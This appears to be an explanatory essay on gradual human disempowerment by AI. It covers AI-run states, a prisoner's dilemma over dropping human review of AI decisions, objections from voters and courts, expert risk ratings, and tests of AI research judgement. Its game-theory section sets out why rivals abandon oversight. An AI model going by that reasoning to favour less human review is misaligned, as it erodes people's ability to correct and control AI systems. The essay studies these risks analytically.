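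The comparison with oil states is only suggestive, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Dependence on taxpayers may matter more for winning rights than for keeping them. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army. A state that automated those jobs would be a new case, and plans such as the Emirati plan to move half of government operations to AI agents are only an early test of it.

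### How a change in one weakens the others

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, so these systems can correct each other. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also let one system distort another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. If AI companies earned most of the money in an economy, they could do this on a larger scale.

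Even a successful correction in one part of society can cause a loss of control in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy what they need again, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it, so they have less power over it and more to fear from it. They might respond by demanding frequent referendums. These would give them more power over the government but also make it more vulnerable to persuasive falsehoods that AI systems spread before a vote. If the government then regulated what AI systems may say, it would gain influence over what citizens believe about it.

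None of these steps is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues give historical examples but don't estimate how strong the effects are. They suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the share of national income that goes to AI, and how complicated laws have become. Without measures like these, it would be hard to distinguish a country that uses AI well from one whose people are losing influence, because both could have fast growth and efficient public services.

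### A game between two states

Competition does much of the work in this scenario, and a simple game with made-up numbers shows how. Two rival states use AI to plan their military and economic policy, and officials in each review every major decision before it takes effect. Review is slow, but it prevents some accidents that would hurt both states. A state that drops review while its rival keeps it can act faster and gain at the rival's expense. In each cell, the first number is what state A gets and the second is what state B gets:

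| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

1. If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it.
2. If B drops review, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it.
3. A therefore does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true of B.
4. Both drop it and get 2, though both would have had 3 if they had kept it.

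Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither leader has made a mistake or been deceived by an AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote the general point, "what is effective becomes mandatory", from a study of competition between states by MacInnes and colleagues.

Verification can change the result. Suppose that when a state drops review, inspectors have a probability *v* of catching it early enough for its rival to drop review too. The cheat then gets 2 if it is caught and 4 if it isn't, or 4 − 2*v* on average. If *v* is above one half, that is less than the 3 it would get by keeping review, so inspectors who usually catch cheats would be enough to deter them. But human review is harder to inspect than a missile silo, which a satellite can photograph. An inspector who finds an official at her desk can't easily tell whether she is studying the file or giving it 18 seconds.

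Repeated dealings can also help. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and each will keep review until the other drops it, then drop it for good. A state that cheats by dropping review first gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). Cheating brings no net gain if the chance that the game continues each year is at least 50%. If the rival takes two years to notice, the chance has to be at least 71%. This assumes that the states remain equals. If a year without review gave one of them a permanent lead, the other couldn't punish it later, so the prospect of future dealings wouldn't deter cheating.

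The most reliable solution is review that improves decisions. Suppose review made each state's own decisions better by 2 points. If its rival kept review, a state would get 5 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If its rival dropped review, the state would get 3 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. Both would therefore keep review without a treaty. The reviewing state must itself benefit, because preventing accidents that mostly hurt its neighbours wouldn't change its choice. The bail studies suggest that ordinary review often fails to improve decisions, since most judges made results worse when they overruled the software. But an officer who recognises a false nuclear alarm, as Petrov did, is worth far more than 2 points to his own country.

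Companies are also tempted to drop review, but a government can fine those that do, while nobody can fine a powerful state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI's role, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. They therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

### Would advisers, voters or courts stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries can drift towards a future nobody wants even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks. One objection is that if every minister had an AI adviser that understood her aims and served them faithfully, the advisers' warnings would prevent this. The game supports Kulveit and colleagues, because an honest adviser to state A would have to tell its leader that keeping review loses her a point whatever B does. It could also explain that both states would be better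 off if both kept review, but she probably knows that already.

The objection still has some force, because good advisers could help the two states negotiate a treaty and design inspections that both would trust. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend work on AI delegates to represent people's interests and on tools for bargaining. Such advisers might well solve the problem between two states that want a solution. They would do less for citizens if their government prefers not to depend on them, because its advisers would serve the government.

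Voters and courts can also reverse a delegation, as the Federal Court effectively did with Robodebt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios show every feedback making matters worse and society sliding into disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have argued over new technologies, organised against them and sometimes changed their course. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval before it arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can empty the bank.

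He is right that the scenario underrates opposition, so a forecast of smooth decline is probably wrong. But opponents need some way to apply pressure. A strike costs an employer nothing if machines can do the strikers' work, and a government with automated police has less to fear from a protest. So it matters whether people object while institutions still need them. Conflict could also speed up delegation if a government that feared its officials replaced them with software.

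Delegation also gets harder to reverse for practical reasons. Suppose a ministry automates its work and stops hiring, and a tenth of its experienced staff leave each year. After seven years, fewer than half remain. A new government could still have the legal right to take the work back, but it would first have to train people to do it.

### If nobody controlled markets or states to begin with

Some people reply that humanity can't lose control because it never had any. No person or group runs the world economy, and states have started wars that most of their people didn't want. Chin and colleagues cite a 2021 article that makes a similar argument. The objection resembles the argument from determinism, but it is about the size and complexity of institutions, so it would apply even if everyone had free will.

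A woman who can decide to have coffee and reliably get it has control over her own supply in Chin and colleagues' sense, even though nobody controls the coffee trade. She would lose that control if AI took her job and nothing replaced her wages. She would also lose it if trading programs bidding against each other made the price of coffee jump unpredictably from day to day. None of the programs would control the price or have the goal of keeping coffee from her.

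Chin and colleagues conclude that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it. For instance, a parliament whose members no longer believed the same basic facts could become unable to agree on any goals, even if no machine had goals of its own. Looking only for a machine that has taken charge would therefore miss many of the losses.

The objection usefully corrects the idea that people now steer their societies freely. Someone living under a dictatorship has very little control over policy. But her ruler still needs people like her to grow food and guard his palace, which gives them some protection that they could lose if he had machines capable of that work.

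### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, including loss of human agency, in late 2025. They did so in a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. They rated the harm each risk might cause by 2030 from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms.

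Loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks, whose average scores ran from 3.44 to 3.49, but two of those five are closely related to the scenario. The experts gave competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race to develop and use AI, a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions, and about 7% with practical, cost-effective ones. For the concentration of power among those who own or control powerful AI, the estimates were 18% and about 11%. Even with those precautions, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%, but loss of human agency was not one of them.

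These numbers don't test the scenario directly. The scenario could take decades, while the experts looked five years ahead, and a loss of $100 billion is trivial compared with permanent disempowerment. The experts' rankings also depended on the question. Relying too much on AI came 20th for severity but eighth when each expert picked the three risks that worried them most.

Disagreement about the long run is much wider. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at about 3%. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance at 50% for just one path to extinction, in which people gradually hand control to machines. There is no set of past cases for judging which estimate is closer.

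The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with guidance from over 100 experts, classes loss of control as a malfunction and threats to human autonomy as a separate, systemic risk. Part of the uncertainty is how fast AI will improve. In February, the report considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which may adopt useless measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

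### Which research decisions can AI make better than experts?

AI companies are deciding how much of their research to hand over to AI, and two tests of AI's judgement from 2026 had very different results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. A model received a research problem, such as improving the data used to train a language model, and described the experiments it wanted. A separate AI agent wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results, so the test didn't depend on how well the model could program. Human experts worked with the same agent under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip.

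Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt on each of eight tasks, drawing on 24 experts in total. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the best models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

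Models did much worse at judging proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error was about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

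The tests differ in what counts as a right answer. In TasteVal, the experiments produced a score within hours, whatever anyone thought of the idea behind them. Nobody ran the proposals in TASTE, so the right answer was whatever the researchers preferred, and a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks every time it disagreed with them. The researchers also often disagreed with each other. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% partly by keeping only pairs with a wide gap in scores. A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that both they and the models lacked the resources to form a considered opinion.

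*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers later published. The agents often identified the same problems as people but proposed the same approaches much less often. Like TASTE, this test is limited because it would count an excellent idea as a miss if no human had it.

A laboratory with a clear target and quick results can therefore hand over the choice of experiments to AI based on its measured performance. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks like that. Bail decisions have some of the same advantages. Choosing which safety problems to work on is more like choosing a foreign policy, because the results may take years and people disagree about what would count as success. Nobody has yet shown whether AI is better or worse than people at such decisions.

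Laboratories could gather better evidence by carrying out a random sample of proposals, including some that the model rejected, and comparing the results a year or two later, but they may not wait that long. Baig and colleagues say that automating safety research might become necessary if automated AI development outpaces people's ability to manage its risks. If a laboratory's agents wrote 1,000 proposals a day, it would need 21 researchers working eight-hour days to spend ten minutes on each.
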